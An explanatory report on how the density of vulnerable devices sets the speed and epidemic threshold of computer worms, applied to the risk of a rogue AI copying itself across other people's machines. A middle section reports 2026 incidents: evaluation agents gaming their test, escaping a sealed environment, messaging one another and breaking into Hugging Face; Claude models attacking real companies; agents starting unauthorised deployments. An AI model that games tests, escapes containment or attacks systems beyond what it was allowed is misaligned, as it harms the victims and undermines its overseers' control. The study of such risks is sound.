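# How the density of vulnerable networked devices shapes the risk of a rogue AI spreading

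## What does it mean for an AI to spread across other people's devices?

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of the people responsible for it. It needs computers to run on, and could get them by breaking into other people's machines and starting copies of itself there. Computer worms have spread in roughly this way since the 1980s. Much of what we can measure about the problem comes from their history: how many machines on a network have a weakness, how soon their owners repair them, and how quickly an intruder gets from one machine to the next. The density of vulnerable devices is the share of machines that an attacker could take over.

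### Worms, botnets and patches

A host is any computer or device with a network address. Hosts include laptops, servers and IoT ("internet of things") devices, which are everyday objects with a network connection, such as cameras, routers and TV boxes. Hosts run software that contains mistakes, and many owners never change the password that came with the device. A vulnerable device is a host with a weakness of this kind that lets an attacker take control, and an exploit is the method the attacker uses to do so. A patch is a fix from the maker, but it protects a device only once someone installs it, so a weakness can stay common long after its patch comes out. A zero-day is a weakness that attackers use before any patch exists.

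An attacker finds vulnerable devices by scanning, which means contacting many addresses, often at random, and noting which ones respond in a way that suggests the weakness. A worm is a program that automates both the search and the attack. It scans for vulnerable devices and uses its exploit to copy itself onto them, without anyone having to open an attachment or click on a link. Each new copy starts scanning too, so the number of infected devices grows exponentially at first. Growth slows when vulnerable devices run short or defenders cut off infected ones.

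A botnet is a set of compromised devices that one controller uses together, for instance to flood a website with traffic. Criminals have often built botnets with worms, which are programs that spread themselves from device to device.

### What an AI has to carry

A classic worm can fit everything it needs into a few kilobytes, but an AI model needs much more on a new machine before it can do anything. It needs its weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up the model, and inference software that runs the model and suits the machine's processor. Because a model on its own only produces text, it also needs a harness, the program that lets it issue commands and use tools. Finally, it needs instructions, the text that sets its task, along with any notes and passwords earlier copies have collected. When all of this works together on another machine, the result is a replica.

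The weights are by far the largest part to copy. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes them as becoming part of the malware's payload, though a copy could also download them from a public site. A small model of nine billion learned numbers, stored at half a byte each, takes up 4.5 gigabytes, about a million times the size of a four-kilobyte worm. Over a connection of 20 megabits per second, the model takes half an hour to transfer, while the worm takes less than two thousandths of a second. The receiving machine then needs enough memory and processing power to run the model at a useful speed, and many cheap cameras have far too little. A usable host is a vulnerable device that can run the model, alone or together with others.

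An AI is larger than a worm but more flexible. A worm's author chooses its exploits in advance, so it can't infect a device the author didn't foresee. An AI could work out how to handle an unfamiliar device when it reaches one. In tests by Zhou and Freeman of the AI company Anthropic, a nine-billion-parameter model got inference running on eight of nine types of hardware.

An AI could also keep its model on one computer and install only a small remote-control program, kilobytes in size, on other machines. But every compromised device would then depend on the computer running the model, and switching that computer off would end the whole operation. A replicator that copied its own weights to other machines would have no such central point, which is why Zhou and Freeman expect it to be hard to shut down even if it doubled only every few days.

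### The routes to computing power

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, described this problem in 2024 as the "rogue replication" threat model. Its analysis starts with an AI already running beyond its developer's control. To grow, the AI would have to acquire computing power, start more copies of itself, and survive attempts to shut them down. Breaking into devices is only one way to get computing power, and each way has its own limits.

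An AI that spreads by breaking into devices is limited by how many are vulnerable, what share of those can run the model, and how quickly owners clean them up. Device density affects this route most directly.

Renting servers is simpler in principle, since cloud companies sell server time by the hour, but an AI would need money and would have to get past the provider's checks on who is paying. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who covers AI risk, reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, had $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as possible. In four runs it earned nothing. Later models may do better, but in the spring of 2026 an AI that had to earn the money for its own servers would have struggled.

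Stolen accounts are the other alternative. An AI with someone else's cloud login can start servers at that person's expense until the owner or the provider notices. Something similar can happen inside an AI company, where agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer) often work with an employee's permissions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined this risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Wiblin's summary, agents at all four could start a small unauthorised deployment with roughly the computing power available to the employee, but they were poor at hiding it and would not have survived a serious investigation. How far an AI can get this way depends on the quality of logs, billing alerts and access rules, so a count of weak cameras and routers is almost no help in estimating it.

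The routes do feed one another. A compromised device may hold passwords, so a network full of vulnerable devices also yields more stolen accounts.

### Who starts the spread, and what moves

The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses "rogue" for agents that take actions not set out in the instructions people gave them, as Tuquero (2026) reports in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*. An AI could begin to spread in that sense, on its own initiative, but a criminal group or a government could also build a self-copying AI and release it on purpose. The vulnerable devices would be the same in both cases, and growth would follow the same arithmetic. Human operators, however, can supply starting servers, money and new exploits, and can step in when a copy fails, though the police can also find them.

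A second phenomenon that often goes by similar names is the spread of harmful instructions from one AI assistant to another through the documents their users exchange. In the larger simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), these instructions reached 60 to 80 per cent of the assistants. The attack does not move any model weights, and each assistant keeps running where it was, with a harmful instruction in its memory. The assistants at risk are those that read shared files, so device density has little to do with how far the instructions spread.

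### The incidents that came to light in July 2026

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly published AI models and datasets, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names cheating as a main cause. The test gave each agent a piece of software to break and a hidden string to retrieve, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed during the incident. Agents that were stuck looked for another way to pass. They escaped an environment that OpenAI had meant to seal off from the internet and left messages for one another in an internal software store.

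On 10 July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. Over the next three days, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents combined such credentials with previously unknown weaknesses and ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the server instances that process datasets. The agents went from a single worker to administrator access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own network on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day.

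Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack. They describe the motive a little differently from OpenAI. They say the agents could already produce the hidden strings and were mainly looking for clues to how the automated scorer would judge them. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read the records. They say they could not check all of its analysis by hand.

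This intrusion used the lighter arrangement described above. The agents put a remote-control program on the workers, as a botnet operator would, while the models kept running for OpenAI's test. Early on 12 July, a large group of those runs stopped at once, including the agents that had been coordinating the attack, and activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply. If the models had copied themselves to outside machines, those copies would not have stopped when the test runs did.

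OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. The prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access, and they treated the real companies as part of the exercise. They got in through weak passwords and services that required no login, without needing a zero-day. One model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and got into one company's application. Another published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. While working towards this, it had tried several ways to raise money for a phone number and failed. Anthropic reports that none of the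 models copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape.

In both companies' tests, agents reached external systems that nobody had told them to attack. The OpenAI case is stronger evidence of agents acting without instructions, because some of those agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised and carried on. The Claude models had been told to attack something and were mistaken about what was real, although one older model continued after recognising that its target was a real company. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* points out that the models in both cases stayed focused on their assigned tests, which did not involve spreading.

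No known public report describes an AI that has kept itself running and multiplied on other people's devices. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, written in October, Sourbut (2026) lists breaking in and breaking out as things that have happened and full escape as still hypothetical. Experiments by Palisade Research and a group in Toronto have shown that AI can spread from machine to machine in test networks. Zhou and Freeman found that the stronger models they tried could complete a simplified version of the whole replication cycle, and they expected small models to reach that level by the end of 2026 if past rates of improvement held.

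### Density depends on the attacker

Let *N* be the number of devices an attacker can reach, and *V* the number of those it can take over. The density of vulnerable devices is *V*/*N*. An attacker that tries addresses at random needs *N*/*V* attempts on average to hit a vulnerable device, so halving the density doubles the average number of attempts.

*V* depends on both the devices and the attacker. Suppose an attacker can reach a million hosts, of which 2,000 have a guessable password, 3,000 have an old unpatched flaw, and 500 have both. An attacker that only guesses passwords faces a density of 0.2 per cent and needs an average of 500 attempts per success. One that can also exploit the flaw has 4,500 vulnerable devices, a density of 0.45 per cent, and needs about 222. If it then discovers a zero-day in a program that runs on 100,000 of the hosts, the density rises above 10 per cent, even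 though the devices have not changed.

The OpenAI and Anthropic cases sit at different points on this scale. The passwords and open services that the Claude models used would have let in almost any attacker. The attack on Hugging Face's workers used previously unknown weaknesses, which a survey of known flaws would have missed. Surveys of weak devices mostly count known weaknesses, so their totals are a lower bound on the number of devices open to an AI that can find new ones.

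Anthropic's third incident does not show that the density of vulnerable devices is one in 9,000. The model's targets were not a random sample of the internet, and nobody knows how many of the other targets a longer attempt would have compromised.

*N* can also change. A firewall may hide an office's machines from the internet but leave them open to any machine inside the office. Compromising one laptop then brings a new set of hosts within reach, often with a very different density of vulnerable machines from the open network. The agents spent most of the 13 hours at Hugging Face moving this way, from machines they already controlled to others that trusted those machines.

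An AI that carries its own weights also needs vulnerable devices that can run the model. If one in ten of the 4,500 vulnerable devices in the example can do so, 450 usable hosts remain, and a random search needs about 2,200 attempts to find each one. None of the other 4,050 can hold a replica by itself, but the AI can still use them to relay traffic, store files or steal their owners' passwords.

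## How does the number of vulnerable devices set the speed of a worm?

A worm that searches at random needs *N*/*V* attempts per vulnerable device. How fast it spreads depends on how long those attempts take and how many infected devices are making them, since each newly infected device joins the search. Code Red, Slammer and Witty, three worms released between 2001 and 2004, chose their targets more or less at random, and researchers measured them closely enough to check the arithmetic.

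### From attempts to doubling time

IPv4, the older and still common form of internet address, allows 2³² addresses, or about 4.3 billion. For a worm that tries all of them, *N* = 2³². Suppose each infected host makes *s* attempts per second. A share *V*/*N* of those attempts reaches a vulnerable device, so early in the outbreak each infected host infects

*K* = *sV*/*N*

others per second. If *I* hosts are infected, the total grows by *KI* per second. Growth in proportion to the current total is exponential: *I*₀ hosts at the start become *I*₀ × e^(*Kt*) after *t* seconds, and the number doubles every ln 2/*K* seconds, or about 0.69/*K*.

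If a weakness exists on 430,000 devices, a density of about one in 10,000, and each infected host makes ten attempts per second, then each host finds a new victim every 1,000 seconds on average. The number of infected hosts doubles faster than that, every 693 seconds, because each new host starts searching straight away.

Exponential growth cannot last, since more and more attempts land on devices that the worm already holds. Let *a* be the share of vulnerable devices infected so far. Only the remaining share, 1 − *a*, can still yield new infections, which gives

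d*a*/d*t* = *Ka*(1 − *a*).

This is the logistic equation, which epidemiologists had long used for diseases that spread in a fixed population. *How to 0wn the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) applied it to worms. The equation's solution is an S-shaped curve. New infections peak at a rate of *KV*/4, when half of the vulnerable devices are infected, and then tail off until the worm has found every vulnerable device. The infected share of vulnerable devices rises from 10 to 90 per cent in about 4.4/*K*, a little over six doubling times.

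The speed of this curve depends on the number of vulnerable devices, because *K* rises in proportion to *V*. Staniford and colleagues remark that the speed depends only on *K* and not on the number of machines, which is true once *K* is fixed. If half of the vulnerable devices disappear and nothing else changes, the doubling time doubles and the final number of infected devices halves. The peak rate of new infections falls to a quarter, because both *K* and *V* have halved.

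The model simplifies by assuming that every infected host searches at the same speed and stays infected, and that nobody patches a device while the worm is spreading.

### Code Red

On 19 July 2001, Code Red infected more than 359,000 hosts in under 14 hours. It used a flaw in Microsoft's web server software for which a patch had been available for more than three weeks. Moore, Shannon and Brown, in *Code-Red* (2002), counted the infected machines by watching large blocks of unused internet addresses, called network telescopes. Nobody has a reason to contact an unused address, so a machine that keeps trying is probably scanning. About 360,000 devices were vulnerable, or roughly one for every 12,000 internet addresses.

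Staniford and colleagues fitted the logistic curve to the hourly number of attempts reaching one organisation's network. The best fit gave a *K* of 1.8 per hour, which means a doubling time of 23 minutes, and put the halfway point of the outbreak at about 16:54 UTC. At that *K*, a worm starting from a single host at 10:00, around the time this one appeared, would have reached the halfway point at about 17:06. Nobody knows how many hosts it started from, but the timing is at least consistent with the fit.

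The fit shows that the curve has the right shape, but not yet that density and scanning speed together produce the right *K*. *Monitoring and Early Warning for Internet Worms* (Zou, Gao and colleagues, 2003) calculates its scanning rate of 358 attempts per minute from the fitted *K* and the number of infected hosts, so putting that rate into the formula is guaranteed to give the fitted value of 1.8 per hour.

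The worm's design allows a more independent check. According to Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002), in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, each copy ran 99 searches at once and gave up on an unresponsive address after 21 seconds. If no address had responded, each copy would have made 4.7 attempts per second, giving a doubling time of 29 minutes. Some addresses responded sooner, letting the search move on, so the true doubling time should have been somewhat shorter, and it was.

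A direct measurement of the probe rate fits less well. Moore and colleagues observed about 11 probes per second from each infected host, which would imply a doubling time of 12.5 minutes, around half the fitted one. Computers usually repeat a connection request that gets no response, so several probes may have belonged to a single attempt, which could account for much of the gap.

*Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), the best-known paper on Slammer, gives a doubling time of 37 minutes for Code Red. The most likely explanation is a mix-up between two measures of the same growth. The earlier Code Red study had fitted a *K* of 1.6 per hour, which gives a doubling time of 26 minutes. But 1/*K*, the time in which the outbreak grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), is 37.5 minutes.

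### A second outbreak with fewer vulnerable devices

Code Red was programmed to stop spreading at midnight UTC and to start again on the first of the next month. By the time it restarted on 1 August, many owners had installed the patch. The two outbreaks are about as close as the internet has come to an experiment on density, because the same worm spread through populations with different numbers of vulnerable machines.

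The second outbreak was clearly slower. Staniford and colleagues fitted a *K* of 0.7 per hour, a doubling time of about an hour. Since the program had not changed, they concluded that the number of vulnerable devices had fallen to a little under 40 per cent of the July figure. The drop appears smaller in the telescope data. Moore and colleagues counted about 275,000 infected addresses by the end of the day, 77 per cent of the July total, and a drop to that level should have left *K* at about 1.4.

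The peak rate of infection provides a check on the two estimates. It was just over 2,000 hosts per minute in July, or about 120,000 per hour, and 29,710 in the busiest hour in August. Because the peak varies with the square of the density, a peak about a quarter as high implies about half the density, which lies between the two estimates. The July figure may be too low, since part of the monitoring failed close to the peak. A higher July peak would put August's density nearer to 40 per cent of July's. The size of the drop remains uncertain, but the worm did grow more slowly when fewer devices were vulnerable.

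Slower growth matters most when something will cut the outbreak short. Code Red had about 14 hours to spread before midnight, when it was programmed to stop. In the model, halving the number of vulnerable devices in July would have lowered *K* to 0.9 per hour, and a worm starting from one host would have taken more than 13 hours to infect half of them. By midnight it would have infected about 110,000 devices, less than a third of the actual number.

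### Slammer and Witty

Slammer began to spread on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Moore and colleagues recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first 30 minutes. They consider this a lower bound because their network telescopes could not detect every copy of the worm. The count implies a density of about one in 57,000 addresses, roughly a fifth of Code Red's.

Slammer spread more than a hundred times faster than Code Red. Code Red had to open a connection to each address and spent most of its time waiting for responses. Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte packet that needed no response, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its internet connection allowed. According to a set of slides on the outbreak, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, a machine with an upload speed of one megabit per second could send about 280 packets a second.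 Early in the outbreak, infected machines sent an average of about 4,000 a second.

With 75,000 vulnerable devices, 4,000 attempts per second give a predicted doubling time of 9.9 seconds. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports a measured time of 8.5 seconds. The undercount of infected machines could explain the difference, since a true total of about 88,000 would give a predicted time of 8.5 seconds.

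Slammer's speed meant that software with few users was no longer safe from scanning worms. Before Slammer, attackers had little reason to release a scanning worm against software with 20,000 users or fewer, because a random attempt would rarely succeed. Moore and colleagues warned that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect 20,000 machines in under an hour.

The Witty worm came close to confirming this on 19 March 2004. It attacked firewall products from one company, Internet Security Systems, a day after the flaw became public. *The Spread of the Witty Worm* (Shannon and Moore, 2004) estimates that it infected at most 12,000 machines, or one in 358,000 IPv4 addresses. Most were infected within about 45 minutes.

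Witty is a weaker test of the formula than Slammer because its scanning rate varied so much. Shannon and Moore report an average of 357 packets per second for each infected host, and 970 while the worm was spreading fastest. Starting from the 160 hosts infected after half a minute, the formula predicts that 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines would be infected in about 40 minutes at the higher rate and almost two hours at the lower rate. The higher rate is more relevant to the growth phase, but somebody who had only the overall average would have got the timing badly wrong.

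Witty also had a head start. It infected 110 hosts in its first ten seconds, when a single copy would have infected about 0.01 hosts on average. Shannon and Moore concluded that the worm's author had chosen vulnerable machines in advance or already controlled them. Errata Security's *The (wrong) theory* (2014) disputes that account. Whatever the cause, starting with 160 hosts instead of one saved Witty about seven doublings, or half an hour at the higher rate, but did not change the doubling time.

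| | Code Red | Slammer | Witty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable devices | 360,000 | 75,000 | 12,000 |
| Density | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 57,000 | 1 in 358,000 |
| Attempts per second by each host | about 6 (inferred from growth) | 4,000 | 970 at the peak |
| Doubling time from the formula | 23 minutes | 10 seconds | 4.3 minutes |
| What researchers observed | doubling in 23 to 26 minutes (fitted) | doubling in 8.5 seconds | most infected within 45 minutes |

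A worm's speed depends on both the density of vulnerable devices and the worm's contact rate, the number of attempts each infected host makes per second. Slammer had about a fifth of Code Red's density but nearly 700 times its contact rate, so the product of the two, *K*, was about 140 times as high. At Code Red's contact rate, Slammer's infections would have taken almost two hours to double.

By the same formula, owners would have had to patch all but about 540 of the 75,000 vulnerable machines to slow Slammer to Code Red's doubling time of 23 minutes. Patching half of them, already a large achievement, would have lengthened the doubling time from ten seconds to twenty. It would still have protected about 37,000 machines, so lower density can be well worth achieving even when it gives defenders almost no extra time.

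### Where the model fails

The model described Slammer well for about 40 seconds, after which network congestion slowed the worm. At 4,000 attempts per second each, 75,000 infected machines would have made 300 million attempts per second. The actual total levelled off at about 55 million per second after three minutes, because infected machines were competing for the same connections and some networks had failed altogether. When Zou and colleagues simulated the outbreak without congestion, most vulnerable machines were infected within three minutes. Slammer actually took about ten minutes to infect 90 per cent of them.

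Witty seems to have slowed in a similar way. At a constant 970 packets per second, it would have infected about 16 per cent of its victims by 1,000 seconds. *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event* (Kumar, Paxson and Weaver, 2005) found that the true figure for most addresses was about a third. The worm got ahead of the constant-rate curve early and lost most of that lead later, as one would expect if its traffic was congesting the network.

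Researchers disagree about what share of vulnerable machines Code Red infected. The fitted logistic curve puts it at 98 per cent by 19:00 UTC. Zou and colleagues, whose 2002 model adds congestion and defenders' countermeasures, put it at about 60 per cent. The number of infection attempts fell during the last few hours before midnight, which supports their estimate, since the simple model predicts a level number. If they are right, a count of infected machines can understate how many were vulnerable, and a density calculated from that count would be too low.

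A faulty random number generator can also slow a worm, even when vulnerable devices are common. An earlier version of Code Red, released about a week before the July outbreak, exploited the same flaw in essentially the same machines. But its random number generator always started from the same value, so every infected host worked through the same lists of addresses. New copies mostly retried addresses that older copies had already tried, so the worm spread linearly instead of exponentially. The later version, which infected 359,000 hosts, differed little apart from fixing this fault.

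Witty's address generator had a milder fault. Kumar and colleagues found that it could never produce about 10 per cent of all addresses and produced another 10 per cent twice as often as the rest. The average number of attempts per address was unchanged, so the fault would have made little difference to early growth, but it protected many of the vulnerable machines at the addresses it skipped.

This accident also lets us test the effect of the contact rate with the density held constant. After 1,000 seconds, Witty had infected about a third of its eventual victims at normal addresses and half of those at the addresses it tried twice as often. If two thirds of machines remain uninfected at the normal rate, four ninths should remain uninfected at double the rate. That would leave 56 per cent infected, which is close to the observed half.

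Because bandwidth varies so much, the average contact rate is a poor description of a typical host. Of the machines infected by the Witty worm, 61 per cent sent between 11 and 60 packets per second, far below the average of 357. One address sent 23,500 per second for at least an hour, although several machines may have been sharing it. A small number of well-connected machines therefore sent much of the traffic. The same number of vulnerable devices could spread a worm at quite different speeds, depending on whether they were office servers or home computers on slow lines.

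Chance also affects a worm's speed, especially at the start, when a few lucky or unlucky attempts can shift the whole infection curve. When Zou and colleagues ran their Code Red simulation 100 times with identical settings, the worm took between 200 and 258 minutes to reach 2 per cent of the vulnerable machines. This variation matters less once many hosts are infected, and Rohloff and Basar worked out when a model can safely ignore some of it.

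A worm's speed also depends on which addresses it searches. IPv6, the newer internet address system, has 2¹²⁸ addresses, so finding 360,000 vulnerable devices among them by guessing would be practically impossible. Inside a company network, where machines often run the same software, the density of vulnerable devices may be far above the internet average. CodeRedII, an unrelated worm that appeared in August 2001, mostly tried addresses near its own, where similar machines were more likely to be.

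The model assumes that each new host starts searching at once. This is nearly true of a worm that fits into one packet, but an AI would first have to copy gigabytes of weights. CodeRedII also spread with a delay, lying dormant for a day on each machine before it began to spread from there. Even so, over the following months Staniford and colleagues confirmed that 125,000 different CodeRedII hosts had attacked a single laboratory's network. A long delay between copies slows an outbreak but does not by itself keep it small.

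## Is there a density below which an outbreak dies out?

In the model so far, infected devices stay infected, so a worm eventually finds every vulnerable device, however rare such devices are. In practice, owners clean their machines, switch them off or disconnect them. A worm then has to infect new hosts faster than it loses old ones, so it dies out if vulnerable devices are too sparse.

### The critical number of vulnerable devices

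Let δ be the removal rate, the share of infected hosts that owners clean or disconnect per unit of time. A host then stays infected for a time 1/δ on average. Early in an outbreak it infects *K* = *sV*/*N* others per unit of time, so over its whole infected life it infects

*R* = *sV*/(*N*δ)

others. Epidemiologists call *R* the reproduction number. The outbreak grows if *R* is above one and dies out if it is below one. The dividing line, the epidemic threshold, lies at *V* = *N*δ/*s* vulnerable devices.

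Zou and colleagues calculated that a host infected with Code Red made 358 random attempts per minute to infect others. If owners clean an infected machine after one day on average, a worm with that rate makes an average of 358 × 1,440 = 515,520 attempts from each host. The outbreak dies out if those attempts reach fewer than one vulnerable device on average, which happens when the density is below one in 515,520, or about 8,300 vulnerable hosts among the 2³² IPv4 addresses. Code Red had about 360,000, so its *R* would have been about 43. To stop it by cleaning alone, owners would have had to clean each machine within 33 minutes on average.

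The threshold is much lower for a faster worm, so no density is safe against every worm. At Slammer's 4,000 attempts per second and the same one-day clean-up, 13 vulnerable machines would be enough to keep an outbreak growing. With the 75,000 that Slammer actually had, the outbreak would have died out only if the average infection had lasted less than 14 seconds.

Removal hardly affects a worm far above the threshold. One-day cleaning would have lengthened Code Red's doubling time by about half a minute. The effect is large close to the threshold, because the doubling time is 0.69/(*K* − δ) and *K* is only slightly larger than δ. In the example, the worm doubles every 17 hours with 16,700 vulnerable hosts and about once a week with 9,200. Without cleaning, the same drop in vulnerable hosts would lengthen the doubling time only from 8 hours to 15.

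An average of one day can include machines that stay infected for much longer. If owners clean nine machines in ten within an hour but leave the tenth infected for ten days, the average is still about a day, so the threshold is about the same.

Delays also matter more once owners are removing infections. If owners removed infections at a constant rate, after one day on average, only 37 per cent of new infections would survive a dormant day like CodeRedII's, and the threshold in the example would rise from 8,300 vulnerable hosts to about 22,600. An AI that needed hours to copy its weights would lose some copies in the same way.

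An outbreak above the threshold can still die out by chance. In this model, a worm that starts from one host has a 1/*R* chance of dying out early, or one in two at *R* = 2. Below the threshold, a worm can still do damage if it starts in many places. Each starting host leads to an average of 1/(1 − *R*) infections in total, including itself, or ten at *R* = 0.9. At that value, a worm with Witty's 160 early hosts would infect about 1,600 machines before dying out.

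### When machines can only infect their contacts

Random scanning lets every infected host try every address, but the viruses of the late 1980s mostly travelled on floppy disks and could reach only machines whose users swapped disks. In 1991, Kephart and White of IBM modelled this kind of spread as a network in which each machine has links to the machines it could infect. The virus crosses each link at a rate β, and users clean each infected machine at a rate δ. If machines have *k* links on average, each infection leads to about β*k*/δ others. Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues explain in *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks* that the virus dies out in this model when β/δ is below 1/*k*. Random scanning is the special case in which every vulnerable machine has a link to every other, and in that case the model's threshold is the same as the one for random scanning.

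IBM also collected incident records from several hundred thousand PCs over six years, which White, Kephart and Chess describe in *Computer Viruses* (1995). Of the thousands of viruses that existed, fewer than 10 per cent had ever turned up in an incident. Kephart and White's earlier paper, *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), attributes this partly to viruses being below the threshold. That is plausible but hard to confirm, since a virus that exists mainly in researchers' collections may never have been introduced to many PCs in the first place.

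The Brain virus, first seen in 1987, is a clearer case. It spread when people started their PCs from an infected floppy disk and then used other disks. As PCs with hard disks took over, people rarely started them from floppies, and Brain nearly disappeared. It turned up only once on the machines IBM monitored between 1990 and 1995. White and colleagues had only informal figures for its earlier prevalence, but the mechanism fits the model, since β fell because people's habits changed, without any deliberate effort to fight the virus.

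A single clean-up does not change the threshold. In March 1992, alarming news stories about the Michelangelo virus led people worldwide to check their computers, and they found many other viruses too. White and colleagues recorded fewer incidents for a few months before the number rose again.

### Hubs

The average number of links is a poor guide to whether an outbreak will die out when a few machines have far more links than the rest. These hubs are likely to catch an infection and then pass it to many others. In *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (2001), Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani studied networks whose largest hubs keep growing as the network grows. They found that the threshold falls towards zero, so even a barely infectious virus can persist in a large enough network.

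The virus persists at a very low level, though. In their example, each machine has at least three links, and the average is six. The threshold for β/δ would be one sixth, or 0.17, without hubs. A virus with a β/δ of only 0.05 survives when there are hubs, but by their formula it infects only about 0.25 per cent of machines.

They proposed this to explain a pattern in records of 814 real viruses from 1996 to 2000. Many types lingered for months at low levels even though anti-virus software usually appeared within days or weeks. Hubs could explain this persistence, but so could slow updating of anti-virus software, and the two physicists assumed the shape of the contact network instead of measuring it. They also wrote that nobody had ever seen a virus grow exponentially in the wild. The Code Red worm did so a few months later, because it scanned for vulnerable machines and did not have to follow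 links between people.

Real networks are finite, which limits how many links their hubs can have, so they do have a threshold, though it can be very low. In *Epidemic dynamics in finite size scale-free networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani calculated that in one type of network with about 10,000 machines, the threshold was nearly ten times lower than the average number of links would suggest.

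For a network whose links are known, Wang and colleagues showed in 2003 a more general formula: the threshold for β/δ is one divided by the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 for each pair of linked machines and a 0 for every other pair. This eigenvalue describes how fast the number of possible infection routes grows with their length, counting routes that double back. Each extra step multiplies the number of routes by a factor that soon settles near the eigenvalue. Well-connected machines lie on more of the routes, so they count for more in the eigenvalue than in a plain average.

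The networks that Chakrabarti and colleagues used to test the formula show how far off the average can be:

| Network | Average links | Largest eigenvalue | Threshold is lower than the average suggests by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random links, 256 machines | 7.7 | 8.7 | 1.1 |
| Email within a research institution | 71 | 83 | 1.2 |
| Artificial network with hubs | 4.0 | 11.5 | 2.9 |
| Email addresses in the Enron archive | 21 | 118 | 5.5 |
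| Connections between internet providers | 5.7 | 75 | 13 |
| One hub with 10,000 neighbours | 2.0 | 100 | 50 |

In simulations on all six networks, infections died out below the predicted threshold and survived above it. Nobody has tested the formula this cleanly on a real outbreak. The map of providers is also only an illustration, because a worm can contact any public address, whichever companies carry the traffic.

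The eigenvalue formula assumes that a cleaned machine can catch the infection again. In the network with one hub, the hub infects some of its neighbours, someone cleans it, and a neighbour infects it again. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2010), in *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks*, showed that this reinfection lets a single large hub keep an infection going across a whole network. When they made cleaned machines immune, the hub could no longer do this. For one type of network, the formula predicted thresholds that fell from 0.11 to 0.06 as the network grew, but the threshold in the simulations stayed near 0.31 at every size. Much of the benefit of removing a worm is therefore lost if the weakness it used isn't fixed. In networks with the most extreme hubs, however, the threshold falls toward zero as the network grows, even if cleaned machines are immune.

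### Why average density misleads

Vulnerable machines also cluster in particular parts of the address space, which can let a scanning worm spread even when the average density is below the threshold for random search. Suppose the worm that makes 358 attempts a minute has only 8,000 vulnerable hosts, slightly below its threshold of 8,300. If it searches the whole internet at random, it dies out. But suppose the hosts sit in ten blocks of 65,536 neighbouring addresses, 800 to a block, and the worm makes half of its attempts within its own block. One in 82 addresses there is vulnerable. Starting from one infected machine, the number of infections in a block at first doubles about every 19 seconds, and the worm soon holds all 800 machines. Before their owners clean them, those machines also make about 200 million attempts outside the block, enough to hit vulnerable machines in the other nine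 blocks some 350 times. The worm therefore infects nearly all 8,000 hosts.

Real clustering is less extreme but still strong. In *On the Effectiveness of Distributed Worm Monitoring*, Abu Rajab, Monrose and Terzis (2005) used three months of logs from more than 1,600 intrusion detection systems. They treated 632,472 addresses that had tried to contact web servers in a suspicious way as machines infected by a worm. Of the internet's 65,536 blocks of 65,536 addresses each, 12,000 contained all of these machines and 5,000 contained 90 per cent of them. The average density in those 5,000 blocks was about one in 580, compared with one in 6,800 for the internet as a whole.

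They then simulated a worm that directs three quarters of its infection attempts at addresses near its own, as the Nimda worm of 2001 did. It took about 1,000 time steps to infect all the vulnerable hosts when they were spread evenly, but fewer than 200 when they were clustered as in the logs.

Infected machines may be less clustered than they appear in the logs. Many providers change customers' addresses from time to time, so over three months one infected home computer could appear as several in the same block. Some of the addresses may also have belonged to people scanning by hand. But Abu Rajab and colleagues found even stronger clustering among machines infected by Witty, which spread too quickly for changing addresses to explain much of that clustering.

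Clustering can also help defenders. In the model, small monitors placed in the 512 fullest blocks would detect an infected host after 300 time steps, compared with 7,544 if placed at random. Those blocks belonged to only 130 network operators, and the advantage depends on the large providers taking part.

### NotPetya

The densest clusters of vulnerable devices are often inside organisations, where outside surveys cannot detect them. On 27 June 2017, malware known as NotPetya began to spread from Ukraine. According to a New Jersey Courts summary of a later insurance case, someone had gained access to the systems of a Ukrainian accounting software company and delivered the malware through its software. The company's customers included Merck, an American drug company with offices in Ukraine.

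Pillsbury (2023), a law firm, quotes the court's finding that the malware infected about 10,000 machines in Merck's global network within 90 seconds. The total later passed 40,000. If the malware started from one machine, 10,000 infections in 90 seconds means a doubling time of about seven seconds, slightly faster than Slammer's. The comparison is rough because these figures come from a legal dispute and no public network recording confirms the timing. Still, people clearly could not have cleaned machines by hand fast enough to bring *R* below one.

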